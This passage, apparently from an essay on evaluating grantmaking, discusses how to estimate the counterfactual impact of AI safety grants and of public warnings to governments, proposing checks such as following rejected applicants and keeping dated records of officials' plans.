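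This is harder to show for a group that was already looking for money. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that the fund considers what additional money would achieve, not only how cost-effective the existing work has been, which avoids the farmer's mistake. The fund also backs proposals that will probably fail but could have a very large effect, such as a policy paper that governments may ignore or adopt. Most such grants should have no visible effect even if the fund chooses well, so a donor would have to judge many grants together.

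Whether another funder would have paid for the same project depends on what is scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that funding is surging but that there are too few grantmakers to spend it quickly. This suggests that a well-known project could easily find another funder, so any one funder's grant to it has little counterfactual impact. A project that only one grantmaker has had time to examine may have no backup at all. (80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and people who work in grantmaking have an obvious reason to think that it matters.)

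Funders could check some of these claims by following the applicants they narrowly rejected. If most of them found other money and did the same work within a few months, the applicants who received grants could probably have done so too. The comparison is imperfect because the rejected projects may have been weaker, or other funders may have taken the rejection as a bad sign.

A public warning to a government has no similar, rejected project to compare it with. Its funders could instead ask officials beforehand what they already plan to do, and keep a dated record of the answers. We would learn more about the effect of the extinction statement from a note dated 29 May 2023 showing that Sunak's staff were already preparing to announce a summit than from any of the formulas.
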